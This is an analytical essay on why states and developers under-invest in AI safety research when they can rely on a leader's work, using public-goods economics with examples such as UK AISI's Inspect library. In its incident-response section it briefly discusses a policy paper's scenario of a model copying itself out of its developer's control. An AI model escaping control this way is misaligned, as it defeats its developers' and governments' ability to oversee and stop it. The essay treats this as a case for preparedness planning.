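# Free-riding on AI safety research: why states and developers that rely on a leader under-invest in their own

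## What it means to rely on another's safety research

AI safety research is work to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes methods for getting a model to do what its developers intend (alignment), attempts to understand how a model works internally (interpretability), tests of what a model can and will do (evaluations), safeguards against misuse, and the analysis of incidents. Governments, companies and charities pay for this work and publish much of it, so a state or company that paid nothing can often use the results. Some that do so may then do less safety research than they otherwise would, which could leave the world with too little of it.

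Inspect, a code library for testing AI models and scoring the results, is a good example of research that others use. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) released it in May 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Inspect was open source and free for start-ups, academics, developers and foreign governments to use, and it was the first such platform released for wider use by a state-backed body.

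Other organisations have used Inspect without having to pay the British government for it. Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced AI models, had already written its own testing framework and run tens of thousands of samples through it. After a three-month trial it switched to Inspect, partly because its staff expected the British team to add features that "would take us months to build ourselves" (Apollo Research, *Apollo is adopting Inspect*). METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, is moving to Inspect from its own tool, Vivaria. When CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the multi-step tests with an agent built into Inspect.

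Some users do give something back. More than 240 people have contributed to the core software, according to UK AISI's June 2026 post *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. When there were only about 50, the contributors UK AISI listed already included other AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and do or fund safety research) and some of the companies that train the most capable models.

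### What travels and what stays behind

Safety research produces papers, software, test results, trained researchers, and a good deal of unwritten know-how. Papers and software are the easiest to share. Anyone can read an interpretability paper posted online or install Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and each additional user costs the institute almost nothing.

Governments can also use another country's test results, though they sometimes can't see the tests behind them. CAISI put its DeepSeek findings on a public website, where any government can read that the model trails the frontier by about eight months. But it keeps one of the tests behind that finding, a programming exercise called PortBench, private, probably because a developer can train a model on a published test, knowingly or not, and a high score then means little. The choice of tests matters, since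 the benchmarks DeepSeek chose put its model level with systems about two months old, while CAISI's suite, which includes private tests, put it level with one about eight months old. A government that relies on CAISI's finding has to trust a test it can't inspect.

People are harder to share, since an engineer on loan to Ottawa can't also work in London. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* describes a partnership under which Britain and Canada planned to second staff to each other's institutes. Secondment is one of the few ways to pass on skills that aren't written down, and this unwritten know-how spreads most slowly. Running evaluations at scale takes secure places to run untrusted code, ways to audit calls to model providers, and computing power to host the models. UK AISI described much of this work as "rarely documented" and said that every serious evaluation team develops it from scratch.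 The institute published its playbook to address part of this problem, two years after it released Inspect. It doesn't share everything, and has also written of "proprietary tools" and of test suites that took its team thousands of hours to build.

Economists have a vocabulary for these differences. A **public good** is one that a party can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can practicably exclude those who don't pay. Goods that run down with use are rivalrous, and goods that an owner can fence off are excludable. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, cross the two properties to get four kinds of good, with international examples of each:

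| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks, Antarctic resources |
| **Non-rivalrous** | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate, disease eradication, a low risk of world-scale war |

The inputs to safety research are mostly private goods. Blomquist and colleagues put computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent in this category, but they find that the resulting knowledge often behaves like a public good. Their example of academic journals suggests that a safety paper is a club good while it is behind a paywall and becomes a public good once it is posted free online. Likewise, the British government could have charged for Inspect, but the institute made the software a public good by releasing it and can't now recall the copies.

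A benefit of one party's research that reaches others who did not pay for it is a **spillover**. Spillovers cross even tense borders. In Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for hacking skill with CyBench, a set of exercises that other researchers had published in 2024. The team also cited METR's measurements of how fast AI agents are improving as a reason to update its risk assessments. (The laboratory has state backing, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.)

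The **leader** is the state or developer that does most of the safety research others use. It need not lead in AI capability, since an institute that trains no frontier models can still lead in testing them. A **follower** is a state or developer that relies on a leader's safety research. One body can be a follower in one kind of work and a supplier in another. The Shanghai team, for example, borrowed CyBench but also expanded its own hacking benchmark, PACEbench, to 32 test environments.

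**Free-riding** means contributing less to a shared good because others supply it, with the result that everyone would gain if the total were larger.

### Telling free-riding from its lookalikes

That definition contains two claims: the follower would do more safety research if it had no leader to rely on, and everyone together ends up with too little. Both claims, only one, or neither may be true when a follower spends almost nothing on safety research, and these cases look much the same from the outside.

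Apollo does less framework-building than it would alone, because it built a framework and then stopped work on it. Its staff reasoned that several teams were solving the same problems in parallel, and that a shared tool would let everyone spend more time on research and less on infrastructure. They also planned to contribute features and tutorials to Inspect. If the hours Apollo saved went into safety tests that others can use, the total amount of safety research rose, and the apparent free-riding is efficient specialisation, in which each party does the part it does best and shares the result. That condition rests on Apollo's account of its own plans, which doesn't show how the hours were actually used. The staff also listed drawbacks, including weeks of migration, less control over design, and slower delivery of features that only they needed. The arrangement depended on the leader continuing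 its work, and Apollo switched only once it felt confident that the British team would maintain the software for at least a few years.

A second kind of low spender lacks the money, computing power or trained staff for safety research, and would spend little whatever others spent. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the expertise to develop and apply safety knowledge remains concentrated in particular institutions and regions, while some countries still struggle to build the basic infrastructure for using AI. Such a country is not free-riding, and a penalty for free-riding would make it poorer without leading it to do more research.

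A government or developer may also neglect safety research because it considers the danger remote or worries more about falling behind. The same paper raises the possibility of a state that ranks the risks of advanced AI below the risk of its competitors having it, and predicts that some developing countries will see safety requirements mainly as a barrier to their own growth. Such a state isn't relying on anyone else's research, since it would skip its own even if no one else did any.

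To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what the follower would spend if the leader stopped. If Britain closed its institute and Inspect were no longer maintained, a free-rider or a specialist would start paying for its own tools. A country without the means would want to but couldn't, and a sceptical one would carry on as before.

Free-riders and specialists both save resources by relying on the leader's safety research. While the leader is still at work, a specialist puts those savings into safety research that others use, whereas a free-rider spends them on something else and leaves undone research that would have benefited everyone. If given money and staff to use as it liked, a country without means would put them into safety research, but a sceptical country would not.

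Leaders rarely stop their safety research, and even if one stopped completely, its followers' response would be hard to interpret. A follower that has relied on others for years may no longer have anyone who could restart the work. Its spending would then barely rise at first, and it would look incapable when it had been free-riding. A leader that quits because it has decided the risk is small may also persuade its followers of this, and their spending would then stay flat for a reason unrelated to their earlier motives. Real followers will often be somewhat short of staff, somewhat sceptical of the risk, and happy to let someone else pay, all at once.

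The next best evidence of reliance is a record of what an organisation did before the leader arrived. Apollo and METR each had a working tool before they adopted Inspect, so it's fairly clear what they would have done without it. There is much less evidence of this kind for governments. The UK government describes its institute as the world's first with state backing, so every later institute opened when a leader already existed, and their budgets can't show what their governments would have spent alone. Budget papers could still help. If they showed that a ministry declined to fund a test suite because the British had one, that would be unusually direct evidence of reliance, though a researcher would still have to ask where the money went instead.

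### How AI safety came to be called a global public good

People used the phrase before there was much analysis behind it. The earliest of the four international statements that Blomquist and colleagues compare is a Chinese report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. They say it dealt mainly with governance, meaning shared rules and what countries can learn from one another's policies.

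The best-known statement came two months later from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likens the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The third meeting was in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, according to the hosts' report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

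IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that loss of control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that because these risks are global, it is necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". It asks states to cooperate scientifically on safety, separately from their competition over AI capabilities. It also calls for agreements on emergency preparedness, for developers to demonstrate that their most capable systems are safe before deploying them, and for independent research funded by a wide range of governments and philanthropists.

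It is a little quick to argue that a danger calls for cooperation because it threatens everybody. A single developer or state could remove some such dangers at its own expense, and the remedy then is to make that party act. The argument also leaves out free-riding. To explain under-investment, it would need the further claim that parties hold back because they expect others to pay.

Blomquist and colleagues argued in a March 2025 paper that nations, companies and research institutions may underinvest in safety, "knowing that they can benefit from others' safety investments without bearing the costs". When many of them do this, total investment falls below the best level for society and leaves too little protection against catastrophic failures. The paper adds that companies have a more specific reason to underinvest, because a developer bears the full cost of a safety measure but captures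 only part of the benefit.

The paper also offers an explanation for why a leader might exist at all. It uses the idea of a "privileged group" from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a standard work on free-riding. Such a group consists of actors with enough resources, and enough at stake, to supply a public good whatever anyone else does. A great power might fund safety research purely for its own protection, and the rest of the world would also benefit.

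They also see problems with calling AI safety a global good. They warn that companies may do less safety research than before if they expect to have to share every advance. The label can also blur the responsibility of the few developers and states that create most of the risk (and who, on one view, should simply pay for it). International statements also define the good differently. As they interpret these statements, the Venice participants meant technical protocols and ways of verifying safety, the Chinese report referred to the capacity to govern, and a declaration by 21 researchers and policy specialists at the UN General Assembly that same September referred to scientific understanding. A follower can quickly copy a published protocol, but it has to build a competent regulator itself.

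The case for under-investment rests on the properties of the good and on analogies with climate change and the supply of vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper doesn't estimate what any follower spends, or would spend without a leader, and its authors don't claim otherwise. Its closing research agenda covers what funding mechanisms could address free-riding in safety research, how to tell real safety improvements from superficial ones, and how far the language of global public goods has ever driven collective action. The phrase has kept spreading since, and Liu and colleagues repeated it in Shanghai in 2026 as a statement of belief. But the authors' sentence about free-riders uses the word "may", so it describes only a possibility, and turning it into a prediction requires a model of how one party's spending responds to another's.

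## Why a follower spends less when a leader spends more

In economists' standard model of how one party's spending responds to another's, each party decides independently how much to pay towards a good they all share, taking the others' spending as given. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, list military coalitions, global environmental problems and open-source software among the model's uses. The model also applies to safety research with little change.

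### One leader and three followers

Suppose that four states draw on the same pool of safety research. State i spends g_i on it, and G is what all four spend together. The state's payoff is

a_i · ln(G) − g_i

The first term is what the state gains from the research, and the second is what it pays. The logarithm means that returns diminish, because every doubling of the total is worth the same to a given state. Going from 10 to 20 helps it as much as going from 100 to 200. The number a_i measures how much the state has at stake. In this example, the leader has a = 100 and each of the three followers has a = 40, so a doubling is worth about 69 to the leader and 28 to each follower, in the same units as the spending (for example, millions of dollars).

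One more unit of research is worth a_i/G to state i and costs it 1. The state therefore keeps adding research until a_i/G falls to 1, which happens when the total reaches a_i. It doesn't mind who paid for that total, so its best response is to top up whatever the others provide:

g_i = a_i − G_others, or zero if the others already provide a_i or more.

A follower wants total spending to reach 40, so it spends 40 if it is alone, 25 if the others spend 15, and nothing if they spend 40 or more. The leader decides the same way but wants a total of 100.

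An equilibrium is a set of spending levels at which no state would gain by changing its own. In the only equilibrium here, the leader spends 100 and the followers spend nothing. At any lower total, the leader would want to add more. Once the total is 100, another unit would cost a follower 1 but be worth only 0.4 to it.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian derived the same result for computer systems whose reliability depends on the combined effort of several people. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and everyone else free-rides. Varian also showed that this person may not be the one who can do the work at the lowest cost. If one follower could do safety research at half the leader's cost, it would want a total of 80. That is still less than the leader supplies, so the leader would keep doing all the research at twice the necessary cost.

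**Crowding-out** is a fall in one party's contribution caused by a rise in another's. In the example, each follower would spend 40 alone but spends nothing when the leader spends 100, so the leader's spending has crowded out all of the follower's. If the leader later cuts its spending, the followers make up only part of the cut, or none of it. After a cut from 100 to 30, they still want a total of only 40, so together they add 10, a seventh of what the leader withdrew. After a cut to 50, they add nothing, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they had never relied on the leader.

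### How much research would be best for everyone

The leader stops at 100 because it weighs the cost of another unit against its own gain alone. At that point the next unit is worth 1 to the leader and 0.4 to each follower, or 2.2 to the four together, and it still costs only 1. The **efficient level** of a public good is the amount at which the last unit costs as much as it is worth to all the beneficiaries combined. The economist Paul Samuelson gave this condition its mathematical form in 1954, in a paper that, by his own account, built on decades of work by Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. For the four states it reads

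(100 + 40 + 40 + 40)/G = 1

so the efficient total is 220, more than twice what the leader supplies.

An obvious way to pay for 220 is in proportion to benefit, with 100 from the leader and 40 from each follower. Economists call this a Lindahl allocation, after Erik Lindahl, who proposed the idea in 1919. It looks fair, and the group as a whole gains about 53 from it. The leader gains about 79, since it pays what it was paying anyway and gets more than twice the research. But each follower loses about 8.5, because the extra research is worth 31.5 to it and its share of the bill is 40. A follower's position under four arrangements is as follows (only the differences between payoffs mean anything):

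| Arrangement | Research the follower can use | What it pays | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement; the leader pays for everything | 100 | 0 | 184.2 |
| Fair split among all four | 220 | 40 | 175.7 |
| The other three keep to the split; this follower stays out but keeps access | 180 | 0 | 207.7 |
| The leader and the others shut it out; it relies on its own work | 40 | 40 | 107.6 |

So a follower has no reason to accept the fair split as it stands, but the leader could persuade it with a side payment. If the leader gave each follower slightly more than 8.5, all three would be better off than before, and the leader would still be ahead by about 53.

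Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, worked out when this problem arises. A contributor is sure to gain from the Lindahl allocation if its share of the cost stays the same or falls, but may lose if its share rises. In their example of two countries with identical tastes, both gain only if each has between four-ninths and five-ninths of their combined income. Large groups do better because, without an agreement, they fall further short of the efficient level and so have more to gain. Likewise, if the worked example had five followers instead of three, the efficient total would be 300, and each follower would gain about 4 by paying its 40.

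Even then, a follower would do better still if the others signed and it didn't. With three followers, one that stays out while the rest contribute gets 207.7, the highest payoff in the table. Because each follower has this incentive to stay out, an agreement that benefits everyone can still fail.

A threat of exclusion removes that temptation. A follower that expects the others to shut it out compares 107.6 with 175.7, and pays its 40. The threat has to be believable, though. Letting one more state use the research costs the leader nothing, so carrying out the threat would bring it no direct saving. It might even do the leader harm, if the excluded state then built something dangerous. (Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made a similar point about military alliances in 1966: a country that lets a recalcitrant ally fall to a common enemy has only strengthened the enemy.)

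### When crowding-out is partial

In the worked example, the amount a state wants to spend on research does not depend on its wealth. A second version of the model includes the state's budget, w_i, and the share of it, α, that the state would spend on safety research if it were alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, observed that defence a country gets free from its allies works like an increase in its income. The same goes for research. If other states provide an amount G_others, state i is in effect richer by that amount, and it wants research to take up the share α of the enlarged budget. The total it aims for is α(w_i + G_others). Subtracting what the others already provide gives its own spending:

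g_i = αw_i − (1 − α)G_others, or zero if this comes out negative.

For every dollar the others spend, the state cuts its own spending by 1 − α dollars, which is nearly a full dollar if α is small.

Suppose two states would each spend 50 on safety research if no one else did. The first devotes 5 percent of a budget of 1,000 to it, and the second devotes half of a budget of 100. If other states then provide 20, the first state cuts its own spending by 19, to 31, while the second cuts by only 10, to 40. The first state treats the free research as 20 of extra income. It would put only 1 of any extra 20 into research, so it moves 19 of its own spending to other uses. Safety research is a tiny part of any national budget, so this version of the model implies that research funded by others crowds out a government's own spending almost dollar for dollar.

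This effect can sharply reduce a group's total spending. Four states with budgets of 1,000 and an α of 5 percent would each spend 50 alone. Once each can use the others' research, each spends about 13, for a total of about 52, which is barely more than one state would spend alone. The efficient total is 200, which they would reach if each ignored the others and kept spending 50.

The formula assumes that a state spends the same share of an extra dollar on research as it does of its whole budget, but the two shares can differ. Olson and Zeckhauser describe a special case in which a country would put all of any extra income into defence, so an ally's spending would not reduce the country's own. They thought this might hold in all-out war, and noted that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. A government that saw AI as an emergency might behave the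 same way, at least for a time.

### Large groups and large members

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group's size affects how much of a shared good it provides. In a large group, each member usually gets too small a share of the benefit to have reason to pay for any of the good, which is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. A small group usually provides some of the good, though less than would be best for the group.

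A testing facility that costs 60 and is worth 40 to each of ten states is worth 400 to them together, yet no state will build it alone. If the facility is instead worth 100 to one of the ten, that state will build it for its own sake, and the other nine can use it. The ten states are then a "privileged group" in Olson's sense. The worked example doesn't show the risk that nobody pays, because its logarithm makes the first few units of research enormously valuable to everyone.

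A privileged group still ends up with too little. If the leader had twenty followers instead of three, it would still spend 100, because that is all it wants for itself, but the efficient total would rise to 900. Varian proved a version of this for identical parties, in which the amount they provide stays the same as the group grows while the efficient amount increases.

Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that the larger members of an alliance, meaning those that put a higher absolute value on the shared good, bear a share of the cost greater than their share of the benefit. They illustrated this with two imaginary countries. Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the national income of Little Atlantis, and their citizens are equally rich and have the same tastes. Suppose that Big Atlantis also spends twice as much on defence. Both countries enjoy the same total defence, and another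 unit costs the same in either country, but it protects twice as many people in Big Atlantis and so is worth twice as much there. Big Atlantis will therefore want to spend more, or Little Atlantis less, until the ratio of their spending is well above two to one.

Under the budget formula, a follower can end up spending nothing. Suppose Big Atlantis has a budget of 2,000, Little Atlantis has 1,000, and both have an α of 5 percent. Big Atlantis then spends 100. Little Atlantis wants total spending of only 55, so it spends nothing.

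Olson and Zeckhauser added that armies also serve purely national purposes, and a country pays for those whatever its allies do. The greater these private benefits, the smaller the shortfall and the imbalance. They concluded that some distrust within an alliance can increase its forces, because members who are wary of each other keep larger armies. A developer that needs a safety method to make its own product work, or a government that doesn't trust foreign test results, has a similar private reason to do its own safety research.

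A leader could try to force the followers to take over by refusing to spend, but Olson and Zeckhauser thought that bargaining usually favours the smaller party. The large country loses more by withholding its contribution, and even if it wins, the small country has little to add. In Varian's version with sequential moves, there may be an exception if the leader can first commit itself credibly to spending nothing. The followers then provide 40 units of research between them, and the leader's payoff is 368.9, against 360.5 when it pays for 100 units itself. The leader gains a little, but the world loses 60 units of research. With these payoffs, committing to spend nothing benefits the leader whenever its stake is less than about 2.7 times a follower's, and here it is 2.5 times.

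The leader would find it hard to commit to spending less. If only 40 units of research existed, another one would be worth 2.5 to the leader and cost it 1, so it would be strongly tempted to start paying again, and followers that expect this will wait. A government would probably have to close its institute and lay off the staff before anyone believed it. People also resent such moves. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which some late contributors gave less than was in their own interest to punish early contributors who had given little.

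### Moving money between contributors

When some states spend too little on safety research, transferring money to keener ones may not raise the total. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proved that transfers among parties that already contribute to a public good don't change total contributions, even if the recipient is much more inclined than the donor to spend extra money on the good. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) generalized this result and showed that it applies to small transfers among contributors, while larger ones can change who contributes and therefore the total.

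In the example of four states with budgets of 1,000, each spends about 13 on research. If 10 moves from the first state's budget to the second's, the first spends about 3 and the second about 23. The second puts all of its extra money into research, and the first cuts its research by the full amount it lost. The transfer changes only how they divide the research spending, since the total is still 52 and each state has as much left for other purposes as before. A transfer of 30 does change the total, because the first state was spending only 13 and can't cut by 30. It cuts its research to zero, and the total rises to a little over 52.

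A contributing government may therefore fail to increase the world's total safety research by giving another contributor a grant. The recipient's institute grows, but the other contributors, including the donor, can then spend less. Earmarking the grant for safety research doesn't help if the recipient was going to spend at least that much on it anyway, because the recipient can move its own money elsewhere.

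Transfers from parties that contribute nothing are different. Faias and colleagues describe a case with one contributor and two free-riders, each of whom gives the contributor a dollar. The contributor spends part of the two dollars on the public good, and if each free-rider values that extra amount at more than the dollar it gave up, everyone gains. The catch is the word "part". A contributor with an α of 5 percent would put only ten cents of the two dollars into research, so two free-riders are unlikely to be enough. The more free-riders there are, the easier it gets, provided someone can organise a collection among them. (A subsidy that lowers the price of each extra unit of research works better than a lump sum, because it changes what the contributor gains from doing more.)

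*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result fails if contributors take into account how their own spending changes the relative prices of other goods. A large state that hires hundreds of safety researchers will push up their salaries, and may well allow for this when it sets its budget. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, total contributions stayed the same after income was redistributed, though individuals adjusted their giving by less than the theory predicts.

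### Where the assumptions bite

The model treats safety research as a single good, so a unit of the leader's work perfectly substitutes for a unit of the follower's. If the leader spends its 100 on tests for hacking skill, but the follower worries mostly about scams in its own language, the follower hasn't received what it wanted and has little reason to cut back. Warr noted that his proof doesn't extend directly to several public goods. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, found that voluntary contributions in such cases typically produce the wrong mix as well as too little overall. For safety research, that could mean plenty of work on the risks the leader cares about and very little on others.

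Everyone in the model also knows what the research is worth, to themselves and to the others. Barbieri and Malueg remark that economists understand this case well and know less about the alternatives. With AI, governments disagree about how great the danger is, and they may take a leader's spending as evidence. Suppose the leader's 100 convinces a follower that its own stake is 120 rather than 40. The follower now wants a total of 120, so it adds 20 of its own. Its spending has risen because the leader's did, which is the opposite of crowding-out. I expect this effect to be strongest when a government has just begun to think about the subject, and to fade once its opinion has settled.

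Finally, the example assumes that the four states meet only once. If they deal with each other year after year, a follower has to consider that the others may stop paying if it does. Under the fair split, that threat doesn't deter it, because it pays 40 and gets 175.7, but would get 184.2 if the agreement collapsed. For the threat to work, the leader would have to take on more of the cost. If the leader paid 175 and each follower 15, a follower would get 200.7 a year. By cheating it would gain about 12 in the first year and then lose about 16.5 in every year after the collapse, so a follower that looks two or three years ahead would keep paying. The leader would still be a little under 4 better off than with no agreement. Repeated dealings can therefore sustain an efficient agreement, but in this case they do so most easily when the leader still pays for about four-fifths of the research.

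### Three predictions

1. A follower's spending moves in the opposite direction to the leader's. For governments the offset should be close to dollar for dollar, as long as the follower is spending something to begin with. A follower already at zero can't go lower, and it may not react to a cut by the leader until the cut is very deep. If followers' budgets rise along with the leader's, and their view of the danger hasn't changed, the prediction is wrong.

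2. The parties with the most at stake pay more than their share of the benefit. Nobody can measure that benefit directly, so researchers usually take national income as a stand-in, as Olson and Zeckhauser did when they tested the idea on NATO. A state with twice the income of another should then spend more than twice as much on safety research. Equal percentages of income would count against the prediction, and so would a small state that outspends a large one in proportion to its size, unless it has some private reason to do so.

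3. A follower spends more on research that it can't borrow than on equally valuable research that it can, and it starts to pay for its own if it loses access to the leader's. In the worked example a follower that the others shut out goes from nothing to 40. Since access makes little difference to a country that lacks the means or doubts the danger, this prediction is the most useful of the three for picking out real reliance.

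## Which safety work can be borrowed and which cannot

In the four-state example, all research goes into one pool and adds up. That fairly describes a library of test questions, but not all safety research. Two half-finished methods for aligning a model don't make a finished one, and excellent safeguards on one company's model don't make a rival model without safeguards any safer.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two kinds of public good for which contributions don't simply add up. With a **best-shot good**, the largest single contribution sets the level for everyone, as when several parties try for a prize that will benefit them all whoever wins. With a **weakest-link good**, the smallest contribution sets the level, as when each party looks after one link of a chain. Hirshleifer concluded that parties acting separately fall further short of the efficient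 level with best-shot goods than with weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory, and their results strongly confirmed it.

### When only the best contribution counts

If the stakes are the same as in the worked example, 100 for the leader and 40 for each of the three followers, but only the largest contribution counts, the efficient outcome would be for one state to spend 220 and the rest to do no research. But the leader stops at 100, as before.

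The followers' remedy is different, though. Under the fair split, each follower did 40 units of research itself. Doing the same here would waste 120 units, since the leader's 100 would still be the best available. To get better research, the followers have to pay the leader to do more instead of doing their own.

An unconditional grant won't work, because the leader would pocket it and stop at 100 anyway. Suppose instead that each follower pays 18 percent of the cost of every unit beyond 100. The leader then bears about 45 percent of that cost, and at that price it carries on to 220. Each follower pays about 22 for research worth about 32 to it, and the leader comes out about 24 ahead. (The temptation to stay out remains.)

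Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the one in which efforts add up, so that only the most motivated party contributes. But these numbers also allow a second equilibrium, in which one follower spends 40 and the leader spends nothing. If research added up, the leader could raise the follower's 40 to 100 by paying for 60 more. When only the best contribution counts, the leader has to pay for the full 100 itself, and it is slightly better off using the follower's 40 for free, as in the sequential version. So a mediocre method that arrives early can discourage work on a better one. How often this happens depends on how much of the first method the second team can reuse, which in AI research is usually a lot.

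Despite the advice against copying, parallel attempts at the same problem can be worthwhile when nobody knows which approach will work. If two teams try unrelated approaches, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. A follower that repeats the leader's approach adds much less to that chance.

### When the worst contribution counts

Now suppose that only the smallest contribution counts. Each state is willing to match the others, but only up to the level it wants for itself, so the followers spend at most 40. If they spend 40, the leader does too, because anything more would be wasted. Raising the smallest contribution by one unit costs 4, one for each state, and is worth 220 divided by the size of that contribution. Cost and benefit are equal at 55, so that is the efficient level for each state.

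This shortfall is much milder. Closing it would be worth about 10 to the four states together, compared with about 53 in the best-shot case. Varian found no shortfall when all parties are identical, however many there are.

A follower can't use the leader's work in place of its own, and it stops at 40 because a higher floor is worth less to it than it costs. At a floor of 55, another unit is worth about 0.73 to a follower, so a subsidy of about 27 percent on its spending above 40 is enough to bring it up to 55. The leader could pay for all three subsidies, which cost about 12 in total, raise its own spending to 55, and still be about 5 better off. Each follower would gain about 2.

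The floor can also settle below 40, because no state gains by spending more than the rest. If they all expect a floor of 10, they will all spend 10. Varian showed that this problem disappears when the parties move in turn and can see what the others have done. He also considered a legal remedy, in which a party that falls short of a standard of care pays for the losses it causes to others. If the standard is set at the efficient level, no party gains by falling short while the others meet it.

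New members can lower the floor. If research costs one follower twice as much as it costs the others, that follower wants only 20, and the floor drops to 20 for everyone. A leader that cares about the floor may gain more by training that follower's staff than by doing more research itself.

### Where each kind of safety work belongs

| Safety work | How contributions mainly combine | Why | What complicates it |
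|---|---|---|---|
| A new alignment method | Best shot | Everyone can adopt the best one | It may not work on other models |
| A test suite | They add up | Tests for different dangers and languages complement each other | For any one danger, the best test may replace the rest |
| Safeguards on each deployed model | Weakest link | Someone planning an attack can choose the model that refuses least | A feeble model is little help to an attacker, however willing |
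| Incident response | Disputed | Different stages follow different rules | See below |

Blomquist and colleagues propose sorting safety work in a similar way. They suggest that fundamental advances in robustness and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) are best-shot goods. Shared standards for safety assessment need contributions from many parties, and basic monitoring is a weakest-link good because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone.

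Safeguards are harder to classify than the table suggests. The weakest link matters when an attacker can choose among several models capable enough to help. It matters much less for harm to a product's own users. If a chatbot encourages vulnerable people to hurt themselves, better safeguards on it protect those people whatever other companies do, so each company's work adds to the total protection. How far a single badly controlled system could endanger everyone depends on how well the rest of the world can defend itself, which is disputed.

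Incident response involves all three rules. One excellent team may be enough to work out why a model misbehaved. Spotting the problem early takes reports from many companies, and each additional report helps. But if copies of the model are running on several cloud services, each service has to shut down its copies.

### Goods that need a minimum total

Some shared goods provide no benefit until contributions reach a certain total. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* describes the standard version, in which a group must reach a target to avoid a loss that would hit every member. Each member wants the group to reach it but would rather the others made the contributions.

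Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of four states 50, and 120 units of safety research between them would prevent it. A state that expects the others to provide 30 each will also provide 30, since that saves it 50. If it expects nothing from them, it will provide nothing, because paying for all 120 would cost more than the catastrophe. Both outcomes are equilibria. The states now mainly need to coordinate, which people are often good at. In the experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), fear of crossing a known danger point made collective action "virtually assured".

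Cooperation can break down when states don't know how much research is needed to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 160 units. Within that range, one more unit of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/80. That is worth about 0.63 to the state that spends 1 on it, so the only equilibrium is for all four states to spend nothing, even though 160 units would spare them combined losses of 200. If the range is instead 100 to 140, one more unit is worth 1.25 to each state, and they can sustain a total of 140 by spending 35 each. In this example, cooperation becomes impossible once the range is more than 50 wide.

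In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) derived such a dividing line and tested it in the laboratory. Earlier work had shown that cooperation collapses when the location of the threshold is uncertain, but that uncertainty about the damage from crossing it makes no difference. The same is true in the example. If the catastrophe is equally likely to make each state lose 25 or 75, the average loss is still 50 and nothing changes. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups with no threshold.

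If AI has a danger point of this kind, nobody knows how much safety research would prevent the world from crossing it. This uncertainty may be a worse problem than in the climate experiments. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier studies modelled the uncertainty as a known set of probabilities, which no one can supply for AI. Research that narrows the range could therefore be worth more than its direct findings. In the example, cutting the range from 80 wide to 40 wide raises the four states' research from zero to 140 units. The analogy has limits, since real governments have other reasons to do some safety research, and AI may have many small dangers rather than a single danger point.

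### Preparing for failures

Developers' published safety policies deal mostly with prevention, such as tests before release and limits on use. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies neglect the capacity to respond together when prevention fails, because developers have little incentive to build it. A company that prepares for failure has to slow down, limit deployment or keep people on standby, while most of the benefit goes to others. It also loses some bargaining power, because publishing a plan commits it in front of regulators and competitors. The preparations also decay unless someone keeps paying for them.

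One of Mengesha's scenarios is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. It isn't obvious whether that is an emergency. The developer, the cloud company hosting the copy and the government would all have to decide what to do, probably without knowing what the others intended. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would describe such cases and each party would file in advance how it plans to respond and what resources it would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. Mengesha acknowledges that some parties might file plans they neither can nor intend to carry out.

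The argument about incentives is plausible, but Mengesha doesn't measure how much anyone spends on preparing to respond. Mengesha also overstates the climate evidence by claiming that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the collapse to uncertainty about location alone. A registry would tell the parties about each other's plans but not where the danger begins. It would help most in the version of the example with a known threshold, where each state is willing to pay 30 if it can count on the others.

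### What a follower can't simply copy

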